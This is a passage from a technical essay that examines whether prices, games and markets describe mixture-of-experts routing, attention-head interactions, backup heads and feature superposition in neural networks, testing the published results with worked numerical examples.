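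In three small models with between 0.43 and 1.18 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 1.54, 2.65 and 1.45 percentage points over ordinary routers with an auxiliary loss. These gains are for the whole system. For the smallest model, the researchers also tested the parts separately:

| Router and balancing method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary router, auxiliary loss | 37.83% |
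| PMR router, auxiliary loss | 38.78% |
| PMR router, congestion prices | 39.37% |

The new router accounts for 0.95 points of the 1.54-point gain, and replacing the auxiliary loss with prices accounts for 0.59. That replacement raised accuracy on four benchmarks and lowered it on three, so the 0.59 is weak evidence that prices improve accuracy. Wang, Huang and colleagues didn't test prices with an ordinary router. There is better evidence that prices balance the loads, because the loads became less even in every layer when the researchers set the prices to zero in the two larger trained models.

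### Prices without agents

The price theory holds for experts even though neither experts nor tokens are agents. Duality requires a table of scores and a limit on each expert's load. The proof compares sums of numbers, without assuming that anything prefers a higher score or is made worse off by a price. The same mathematics could put a price on other limited resources in a network, such as its dimensions.

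Describing the tokens as buyers who each pick the best deal at current prices is still reasonable. It gives the right assignments because picking the best deal is the same calculation as picking the highest biased score. But the description adds no predictions beyond that calculation, and it can mislead readers who expect the experts to respond to prices as firms would.

Under DeepSeek's rule, raising an expert's price doesn't push its scores up. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that the bias gets no gradient and doesn't enter the weights on the experts' outputs, and that without a balancing loss the router gets gradient only through those weights.

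The experts also fail the three tests for a bidder. They have no gain of their own for a price to reduce, the training program sets the price, and the price changes in response to a count of tokens. Unlike the modules in Holland's bucket brigade, no module here hands over money. Incentive compatibility isn't an issue, because the program can read every score directly.

### Changing scores and the choice of target

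A price that balances one batch may not balance the next, because training keeps changing the scores. Suppose the gap in the four-token example is 0.4, and training then raises all of A's scores by 0.2. Three tokens now go to A, and the gap has to rise above 0.5 to restore the balance. With DeepSeek's usual step of 0.001, the gap grows by 0.002 per batch, so this takes about 50 batches. A larger step would restore the balance sooner, but Wang and colleagues found that a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training.

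Later users have changed the rule for this reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps the step at 0.001 during an early warm-up period and then gradually shrinks it to zero, because the model's developers think a constant step does harm once the routing has mostly settled. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), a project on brain scans, found that the original rule didn't keep the loads well balanced, so it made each step proportional to the imbalance and capped the size of the biases.

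One price per expert also can't balance every small group of tokens that the hardware processes together. Neitemeier and colleagues trained models with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, and calculated the balancing biases exactly. Over a whole training step, the busiest expert in the worst-balanced layer received 1.74 times its fair share of tokens. Within the small groups, the busiest expert received 6.4 times its fair share on average. A group of mostly computer code may need different prices from a group of legal texts, but each expert's bias is the same for both.

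The theory also takes the load limit as given. Engineers want equal loads to keep every GPU and expert in use, but they could choose a different limit. Li notes that when several experts share a device, balancing the load across devices can be enough, even if the experts' own loads differ. That limit would lead to different prices for the same scores. The shadow price also measures a loss in total router score, which is only a rough guide to how much worse the model's predictions become.

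Balanced loads don't guarantee better predictions either. In *Latent Prototype Routing*, Yang (2025) balanced the loads almost perfectly by grouping similar tokens, without using prices. Inequality was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts have equal loads and close to 1 when one expert has nearly everything. In a small model based on Qwen3, the coefficient fell from 0.707 to 0.057, but the test loss rose slightly, from 3.666 to 3.685. The same happened in models based on Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3. Yang's explanation is that some kinds of token are much more common than others, so experts that specialise in one kind will have unequal loads.

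## Attention heads as players in a game

In one kind of competition in attention, token positions inside a single head compete for shares of a fixed total, as in the earlier softmax example. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) describes a game at this level, with the tokens as players. Each head scores the tokens with measures of credit from game theory and solves its equations independently of the other heads.

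Attention heads don't divide a fixed total output among themselves. If one head adds (1, 0) to the residual stream and another adds (0, 2), the sum is (1, 2). Doubling the first head's output gives (2, 2) and leaves the second head's contribution unchanged. The rescaling step that follows links the heads weakly. It divides the stream by a measure of its size, so a larger output from one head slightly shrinks what later layers receive from the others. Any stronger competition between heads has to come from training.

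### Private costs and a common potential

Chakrabarti and Balachundar give each head a credit share, π, and the shares add up to one. A head's private cost is:

private cost = π × cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × the head's squared weights, added up

The second term is a common penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. The two researchers prove that this is a weighted potential game, whose common function is:

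potential = cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × each head's squared weights divided by its π, added over all heads

The gradient of a head's private cost is always π times the gradient of the potential. Suppose a head has a share π of 0.25, one of its weights is 3, α is 0.1 and the loss gradient for that weight is 2. The private gradient is 0.25 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The potential's gradient is 2 + 0.1 × 3/0.25 = 3.2, and a quarter of that is 0.8. Points where the potential's gradient is zero are therefore first-order equilibria, and gradient descent on the potential approaches them.

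The theorem is right, but ordinary training doesn't minimise this potential. Ordinary training applies the same weight penalty to every head, while the potential penalises a head with a share of 0.05 ten times as heavily as a head with a share of 0.5. If all the shares are equal, the potential also penalises every head equally, but more heavily than ordinary training does. The analyst chooses the shares, and the training program never sets or uses them. They matter because each head's objective in this game includes only part of the error but all of its own weight penalty, which is why the units in the two-unit example free-rode.

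Chakrabarti and Balachundar object mainly to two externalities. A head that duplicates another wastes capacity, and heads with correlated errors make *hallucinations* (confident false statements) more likely. They argue that a head's payoff includes neither effect. But each head's gradient already includes any harm to the predictions, as in the joint training of the two units, so the loss leaves out only duplication that doesn't harm the predictions.

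The paper's "social" objective counts such duplication as waste by adding two terms to the cross-entropy, one for the overlap between the heads' information and one for the total information the heads keep about the input. Ordinary training never computes either term, and a network trained on one objective will usually score worse on another, however many players it has. A single player that controlled every weight and minimised the cross-entropy would also miss the social optimum, whereas a real coordination failure, such as the one between the two free-riding units, would disappear under a single player.

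### The price-of-anarchy bound

The *price of anarchy* is the social cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In the two-unit example it was 0.375/0.333, or about 1.13. Chakrabarti and Balachundar bound it with a matrix, G, that has one entry for each pair of heads. The entry is the product of two similarities, each between −1 and 1:

- *Weight alignment* compares the matrices that the two heads use to write to the stream.
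- *Gradient alignment* compares the training signals that reach the two heads.

If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the entry is 0.2. The overall interaction strength, Γ, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, leaving out each head's entry with itself. With only these two heads, Γ is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. The theorem states:

price of anarchy ≤ (1 + β_R + β_C) / (1 − (L/α) × Γ²)

Here β_R and β_C are the weights on the two extra terms in the social objective, and L limits how quickly the loss gradient can change. If both β's are 0.1 and (L/α) × Γ² is 0.2, the price of anarchy is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If (L/α) × Γ² is 0.9 instead, the bound rises to 12. The theorem gives no bound unless Γ² is below α/L.

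The bound covers a different game from the one above. This second game also penalizes each head for its overlap with other heads and for the information it keeps, so the bound doesn't show how inefficient ordinary training is. The proof also assumes a full Nash equilibrium, while training yields only a first-order one.

Two steps in the proof are also doubtful. The first assumes that heads affect each other's gradients only in proportion to their entry in G. Suppose two heads write to a two-dimensional stream. One head's output matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the other's has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Their weight alignment is 0, so their entry in G is 0. Yet both write only to the stream's first dimension, so the best output for each depends on what the other adds there. The second step requires the charges to add up to at least the overlap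 and information terms in the social objective, but the paper explicitly assumes they add up to at most those terms.

A corollary connects the bound to hallucination, defined as a gap of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The probability of hallucination is at most the social cost divided by 2δ². With a social cost of 2 and a δ of 0.5, that limit is 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

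Chakrabarti and Balachundar then treat this upper limit as a proportional relationship and fit a curve to their training runs. The curve, which uses Γ where the theorem has Γ², accounts for about half of the variation in hallucination scores (R² = 0.53). It is almost straight near the fitted values, so a straight line relating errors to head coupling would probably fit about as well. The result is some evidence that head coupling and hallucinations are correlated, but it doesn't test the game-theoretic model.

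### GAME-LoRA

The practical method, GAME-LoRA, fine-tunes a model with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. GAME-LoRA also adds two *regularisers*, terms in the loss that favour some solutions over others. Chakrabarti and Balachundar compute both at layer 19 of a 24-layer model.

The first regulariser, the negative logarithm of the determinant of G, penalises strong coupling far more than weak coupling. For two heads whose entry in G is g, it is roughly −log(1 − g²), which is 0.04 when g is 0.2 and 1.66 when g is 0.9. The second, *Barlow Twins*, correlates each number in one head's output with each number in another's, and pushes the correlations between matching positions towards 1 and all others towards 0.

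They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters, on 20 million tokens. The baseline used the same data and the same kind of adapters, but only the cross-entropy loss. The scores are averages over three seeds. Another table in the paper labels these as evaluation seeds, so they may not capture the variation between training runs.

| Benchmark | Baseline | GAME-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
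| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.458 | 0.491 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.376 | 0.445 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| MemoTrap | 0.642 | 0.650 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | 0.252 | 0.263 |
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| MMLU | 0.477 | 0.469 |
| Natural Questions | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| PopQA | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| WikiText (lower is better) | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| Winogrande | 0.573 | 0.565 |

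The first six benchmarks test for hallucination, and the average relative gain on them is 8%, or about 3 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from HaluEval, where the model judges whether a text contains a hallucination. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often there, even the improved scores are no better than guessing.

On the other five benchmarks, which test knowledge, the reported average change is −0.1%. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande each fell by 0.8 points. These drops don't show in the average because it uses relative changes, so a rise from 0.066 to 0.067 on Natural Questions nearly cancels the fall on MMLU. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one HaluEval score rose by 13.5%, while Natural Questions fell by 2.4% and Winogrande by 1.9%.

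GAME-LoRA still did better on hallucination than the four other methods compared. The best of these, which changes only how the model picks its words, gained 4.5%. The two regularisers also worked better together than apart. Barlow Twins alone gained 5.1%, and the determinant term alone gained 1.7%.

### Coalitions, taxes and portfolios

Chakrabarti and Balachundar also report that heads formed coalitions. They sorted the heads into groups and found that coupling had risen by 0.010 on average for the 24 pairs within groups, and by about 0 for the other 67 pairs. But they formed the groups from the *final* matrix. Sorting heads by their final coupling tends to put pairs whose coupling has grown into the same group, even if the growth was random. (The paper gives the layer 16 heads, but 24 and 67 pairs add up to the number for 14 heads, which is also the figure in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*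 (2024).)

GAME-LoRA can be described without treating heads as players. It adds two terms to a single loss and trains all the adapters on the sum. Chakrabarti and Balachundar call the terms taxes on externalities, but the Barlow Twins term is a poor tax on duplication, because two identical heads satisfy it perfectly if the numbers in each head's output are uncorrelated with one another. They designed the term this way so that heads could not hide shared information by rotating it. When they pushed all the correlations between heads towards 0 instead, hallucination scores were 3–5% worse.

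The best reply is that the game view earned its keep by suggesting which regularisers to try. A theory can be wrong about heads and still point to a useful experiment, and the combined method did beat its parts. However, the same two researchers had already used Barlow Twins on the same base model, with the same amount of data, four months earlier. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, applied it to parallel copies of a model, each with its own adapters, and derived it from the theory of investment portfolios. Averaging P copies leaves this fraction of one copy's error variance, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

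remaining variance = (1 − ρ)/P + ρ

With four copies, the fraction is 0.25 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.625 if their correlation is 0.5. Hallucination scores improved by 14.6% on average, although this figure uses the best number of copies for each benchmark. The explanation relies on errors cancelling out, and no copy has a payoff.

The game analysis was also an unreliable guide to which pairs to penalise. Its bound depends on strongly coupled pairs, which suggests penalising those most. GAME-LoRA instead gives its Barlow Twins term more weight on weakly coupled pairs, and the opposite weighting made both hallucination and knowledge scores worse. Only the determinant term and the idea of combining it with Barlow Twins can fairly be credited to the game analysis.

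### Dividing credit without self-interest

Cooperative game theory also calls the parts "players", but it doesn't require them to want or choose anything. Given a value for every possible subset of the parts, it provides ways to calculate how much each part or combination contributes. This suits attention heads because a researcher can switch heads off and measure the effect.

Suppose a network scores 3 with only head A, 2 with only head B, 4 with both and 0 with neither. A head's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the score across every order of switching the heads on. A adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. B's value is 1.5, and the two add up to the full score of 4. The *Harsanyi dividend* of the pair is the score of both heads together minus their separate scores, which is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The dividend of a larger group is its score minus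 the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it, including single heads.

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, calculated dividends for the heads in four language models. Groups of heads in these models share some of their matrices, so the researchers treated each group as one player, which gave eight players and 256 subsets per layer. The payoff was the log-odds of the right answer, so a probability of 0.8 gives log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. They switched a player off by making its attention almost uniform. Most dividends were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some were negative.

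Two heads can have a negative dividend just because they overlap, though negative dividends have been interpreted as "implicit competition". If heads A and B carry the same information and the network scores 3 with either or both, their dividend is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, even though neither head interferes with the other.

Their method, Game-theoretic Attention Calibration, uses the dividends to adjust a trained model without further training:

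1. In each layer, find the combination of heads with the largest dividend and leave those heads alone.
2. In every other head, find tokens after the first whose average attention is above 0.1.
3. Cut the attention on those tokens to a tenth, and share what this frees among the remaining tokens in proportion to their attention.

For example, if the second token is over the threshold, a row of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes about 0.55, 0.03, 0.28 and 0.14. The method uses interactions between heads to decide which heads to adjust, but the adjustment changes how tokens compete within a head.

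| Model | Text classification, before and after | Multiple choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% → 77.0% | 81.8% → 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.2% → 80.1% | 88.9% → 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.8% → 80.3% | 88.5% → 91.4% |

About 4 of the 10.5 points Llama gained in text classification come from one dataset, on which accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%. Choosing the right heads seems to matter, because adjusting all of them made the model worse. The method needs examples with known answers to calculate the payoffs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra player.

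Qu and colleagues also found that the sum of the dividends rose sharply after calibration, and took this as a sign of better cooperation. But by definition, the dividends add up to the payoff with every head switched on. A higher sum therefore means that the model gave the right answer a higher probability, whether or not the heads cooperated better.

### A price on computation

Reddy, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Economics in Large Language Models*, go further and describe heads and neurons as rational agents that bid for computing resources. Their equations contain no bids, however. An agent's payoff is its effect on the model's task loss, which all the agents share. The incentive is a penalty added to that loss:

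total loss = task loss + λ × computing cost

The paper calls λ the price of computation and the penalty a tax. The penalty adds up the absolute values of the attention scores and of the neurons' outputs. This is a standard way to make a network's activity sparse, and it doesn't give any head its own payoff.

With λ at 0.0001, a small language model called BERT needed 44% fewer operations, and its accuracy on a test of logical inference fell only from 84.5% to 83.9%. Its score on a grammar test fell more, from 59.1 to 56.2. It's hard to say how the attention part of the penalty helped. If it applies to the shares after the softmax, it is constant, because the shares always add up to one. If it applies to the scores before the softmax, it pushes them towards zero, which makes attention more even. Penalising attention alone reportedly still cut operations by 28%, so the program may have used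 a different formula from the printed one.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that ordinary models behave rationally under scarcity. They let each token attend only to the k best-matching tokens and measured how unequal the attention was with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient rose from 0.58 to 0.82 as k fell from 512 to 32. But the restriction forces this result. A head that spread its attention evenly over the permitted tokens would go from 0 to 0.94, because 480 of its 512 shares would be zero.

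### Spare heads and backup heads

In a 2019 study cited by Qu and colleagues, Michel and colleagues removed a large share of a model's heads after training without much loss of performance. Chakrabarti and Balachundar explain this redundancy as free-riding. A simpler explanation is that the shared cross-entropy loss does not penalize spare heads, so gradient descent does not tend to remove a duplicate that leaves the predictions as good as before.

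Some heads look unnecessary only because others compensate when they are removed. Researchers usually study this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They measure the *margin*, the difference between the two names' *logits* (scores before the final softmax). In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that contribute most to supplying the right name. The margin changed by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

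Gong and colleagues find backups by testing each head with and without the main heads present, then ranking heads by how much more each one matters when the main heads are missing. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The change between the two tests is a sum of the same kind of terms as Harsanyi dividends, applied to damage, although it is derived without reference to players. A backup that replaces a main head perfectly also gives the pair a negative dividend, so a helpful backup can count as "competition" in Qu and colleagues' terms.

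It's tempting to describe a backup as a rival that moves in when a competitor leaves the market. But the weights stay fixed throughout these tests, so no head learns anything from the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't even switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, s, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured what later components contributed to the answer. The results roughly followed a straight line:

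contribution = constant + slope × s

For example, a component with a constant of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5 contributes −0.3 at normal signal strength, 0.2 when the signal is neutral and 0.7 when it is reversed. The component already opposes the signal in the intact network, and its contribution rises steadily because that opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. The contribution of a component that switched on only once the signal had weakened enough would stay flat at first and then rise.

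Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The fixed weights also predicted which slopes would be steepest, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the test could reach followed the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in the larger models and chose components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so other kinds of backup may behave differently.

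Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the margin. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from a net rise in the other components' contributions, and 0.14 from the rescaling step.

They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. After they removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest (12 billion) restored only about 0.12. The measured contributions explain much of this difference, which the idea of rivals filling a gap does not account for. The suppressing heads took away about 1.1 logits in the smallest intact model and 0.2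 in the largest, so the largest had much less suppression to release.

This evidence favours explaining the heads' behaviour by fixed weights and a shared loss rather than treating heads as players. It also casts doubt on the idea that all duplication is waste. In the largest Pythia model, the harm from removing the main heads rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits when selected backup heads were prevented from responding. Reducing the overlap between heads could weaken this protection, but Chakrabarti and Balachundar didn't test whether models trained with GAME-LoRA lose more performance when heads are missing.

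## Features sharing too few dimensions

Attention heads have no fixed total to divide among themselves, but features come close to having one. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores more features than that, which is called *superposition*, some directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up traces of others, called *interference*. Because the space is limited, the bidder model is more likely to fit features than attention heads.

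### A small model of crowding

Superposition was already a familiar conjecture when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small trained networks. Their main model compresses a list of features into a shorter vector and then reconstructs the list:

1. Each feature is 0 on some share of inputs and a random number between 0 and 1 on the rest. A feature that is usually 0 is *sparse*.
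2. The model multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results.
3. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum and the feature's direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by an importance that the experimenters chose for that feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were never absent, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

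Elhage and colleagues show that without a ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, two features can point in opposite directions and rarely interfere with each other. When only one of them is present, the other's reading is negative, and the ReLU turns it into the correct answer, 0.

Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and share one dimension in opposite directions. The model stores the first feature minus the second.

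| Features present | Probability | Stored number | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

When two features share a dimension, the expected error is 2p². If the model gives the whole dimension to one feature and always guesses the other's mean, the expected error is p(1 − p). Sharing is better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it.

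The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same example to show how much the result depends on the readout. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The total error is then p(1 − p), so sharing is no better than dropping a feature.

The best option also depends on the features' relative importance, meaning how much errors on each one count. At p = 0.05, sharing is the best of these options unless one feature is more than 18 times as important as the other, in which case it is better to drop the less important one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar problem and found abrupt switches between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own dimension.

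### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these patterns into a theory of how a network divides its dimensions. They define a feature's *capacity* as the fraction of a dimension it has. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, then:

capacity of feature i = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, because every other term is 0. Two opposite directions of length 1 have a dot product of −1, so each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Three directions at 120° to each other have dot products of −1/2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. A feature that the model drops has a capacity of 0.

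Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions. The regular arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found use up the whole total:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at fractions like these. They suspected the geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model.

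### The price of a dimension

Scherlis and colleagues treat the division as a budget problem. The aim is to choose capacities between 0 and 1 that make the loss as small as possible, without the total exceeding the number of dimensions. A feature's *marginal benefit* is the rate at which the loss falls as its capacity grows. At the best division, there is one number, λ, that fits every feature:

- If the capacity is between 0 and 1, the marginal benefit equals λ.
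- If the capacity is 0, the marginal benefit is at most λ.
- If the capacity is 1, the marginal benefit is at least λ.

Suppose two features share dimensions and have marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first would lower the loss by about 0.02, so the original division wasn't the best one. This argument fails for a feature with a capacity of 0, which has no capacity to lose, and for a feature with a capacity of 1, which can't use any more. Features can therefore stay at 0 or 1 with marginal benefits far from λ.

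λ is the shadow price of a dimension, much like the price of a place at a busy expert. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that some set of directions achieves every permitted division.

Splitting a dimension between features can be best when the marginal benefit of capacity falls as a feature gets more of it. If the marginal benefit rises instead, the best division gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing.

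Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that has to output a weighted sum of squared features. Let v be a feature's weight in that sum, C its capacity and k its *kurtosis*, a measure that is high for features that are usually 0 and occasionally large. With the best length for each direction, the formula is:

marginal benefit = 2 × [(k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2)]²

The benefit falls as C increases only if k is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Suppose four features share two dimensions. Each feature is nonzero one time in 23 and always has the same size when it is nonzero, which makes k equal to 23.

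| Importance (v) | Capacity | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.42 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.61 |

The price of a dimension is 2.42, so an extra hundredth of a dimension would lower the loss by about 0.024. A whole extra dimension would lower it by only 1.28, because the benefit shrinks as the two middle features gain room.

If the features were buyers who paid for capacity and valued it at the reduction in loss it brings, each would buy until its marginal benefit fell to the price. At a price of 1, the four would buy about 2.7 dimensions in total, more than the layer has. At a price of 4, they would buy about 1.7. At 2.42, they would buy exactly 2, in the amounts shown in the table. A market of features would therefore divide the capacity in the same way as a planner who minimised the loss.

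They agree neatly here because each feature's marginal benefit depends only on its own length and capacity, a result that surprised Scherlis and colleagues. In other networks, the value of capacity to one feature could depend on how much the others have, and the price alone would then not determine that feature's demand.

### What one price can and can't predict

The economic reading correctly predicts the broad pattern. Unimportant features get no dimension, very important ones get one each, and those in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough. Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of their network with three different activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, and found the same general pattern each time. They also derived the pinning at 0 and 1 that Elhage and colleagues had observed.

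Not every network divides capacity as smoothly as the table shows. In the 2022 model of Elhage and colleagues, capacities stay close to 1/2 over a wide range of importances. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can share a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Scherlis and colleagues explain that this model tends to sort features into small groups at right angles to each other. If the groups use all the available dimensions, the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number, so a pair can't give a tenth of a dimension to a feature outside it.

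A single price also doesn't reflect which features share dimensions with each other. In the two-feature example, if the features never occur together, pointing them in opposite directions causes no error. If they always occur together, opposite directions cause an error of 2p, or 0.1 at p = 0.05, while pointing them in the *same* direction stores both perfectly. Each feature's capacity is 1/2 in all these cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the same overlap does more damage when the interfering feature is common, because the interference affects more inputs.

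In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, features that occur together were at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't, while features that never occur together pointed in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues (2026) later found that correlated features can help reconstruct one another, which produces clusters and circles. The theory of Scherlis and colleagues assumes independent features, so it doesn't cover these cases.

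λ also reflects only what the training loss measures. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their models became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. The training loss did not include such attacks, so λ does not reflect the protection gained by keeping features apart.

### Features have no bids to raise

A feature's importance and frequency come from the task and the data, so a feature can't raise its offer as Ruth could. The closest thing it has to a bid is the length of its direction vector. In the four-feature example, the features with importances of 0.7 and 0.5 share one dimension and have squared lengths of 0.66 and 0.44. Each one's capacity is its share of their total squared length, so their capacities are 0.6 and 0.4.

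Doubling the first feature's squared length to 1.32 would raise its capacity to 0.75 and cut the other feature's to 0.25, but it would also raise their combined loss from 1.28 to 10.86. A bidder that gained from capacity would make this change, but gradient descent would reverse it. This is the kind of case needed to answer the third question, and here the weights follow the shared loss.

Interference also distorts both features' readings, whereas an auction harms only the loser. When Ruth wins the lamp, Omar goes without it, but Ruth's lamp is unaffected. If two feature directions have a dot product of 0.3, each feature adds 0.3 times its value to the other's reading. The shared loss counts both errors, as it does when two units are trained jointly, so neither error is an externality.

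Changing the loss can change how a network divides its capacity among features, even if the features stay the same. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a ReLU for each of 100 sparse features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When trained on higher powers of the error, it spread the errors almost evenly over all 100. With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

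Higher powers penalise large errors more. Suppose a network can either drop one of two features, with an error of 1 on that feature, or let them share, with an error of 0.8 on each. With squared error, dropping one gives a total of 1 and sharing gives 1.28, so dropping is better. With the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better. An earlier experiment of this kind seemed to show sharing under squared error too, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the apparent advantage to a linear mixing term that the set-up had added to the task.

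Features also don't resist removal, although the market picture suggests they would, as a firm might fight to stay in business. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged in a pentagon, each present 5% of the time, and trained new models with one feature's frequency changed. The other features were farther from it when it was more common and closer when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best model no longer represented it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

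Training can still produce something that looks like a feature resisting removal. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between a pentagon and two pairs, so training often stops at the worse arrangement. They had to train each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. A feature can therefore survive even though dropping it would lower the loss. But the obstacle lies in the path between the two arrangements. It should also keep out features that are worth adding, and a feature with a direction of length 0 can hardly be defending its position.

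### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as the widely accepted explanation. There are at least three others, none of which requires a shortage of dimensions, so a polysemantic neuron is not necessarily a sign that features are competing for them.

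*Rotation* is the simplest. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and each has a capacity of 1. But both neurons respond to both features, so the features would appear crowded to someone looking only at the neurons.

Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes caused several features to share a neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity kept them there. The shadow price of a neuron in such a network would be zero, because spare neurons are already available.

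People may also read some apparent meanings into the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to examine the sentences that scored highest on a neuron-like coordinate or a random direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description of what a neuron responds to is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the neuron that way.

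In toy models, neurons can acquire several meanings because the network has too few dimensions or by chance. Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### Evidence from trained models

Nobody has yet shown directly that an inner layer of a trained network holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that showing this would require a list of features, a type of readout and a limit on the error. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, unlike those of a toy model, which its designers build in.

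Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the early layers of language models that responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly. These results suggest that features share neurons, but the researchers didn't try to count whether features outnumber neurons.

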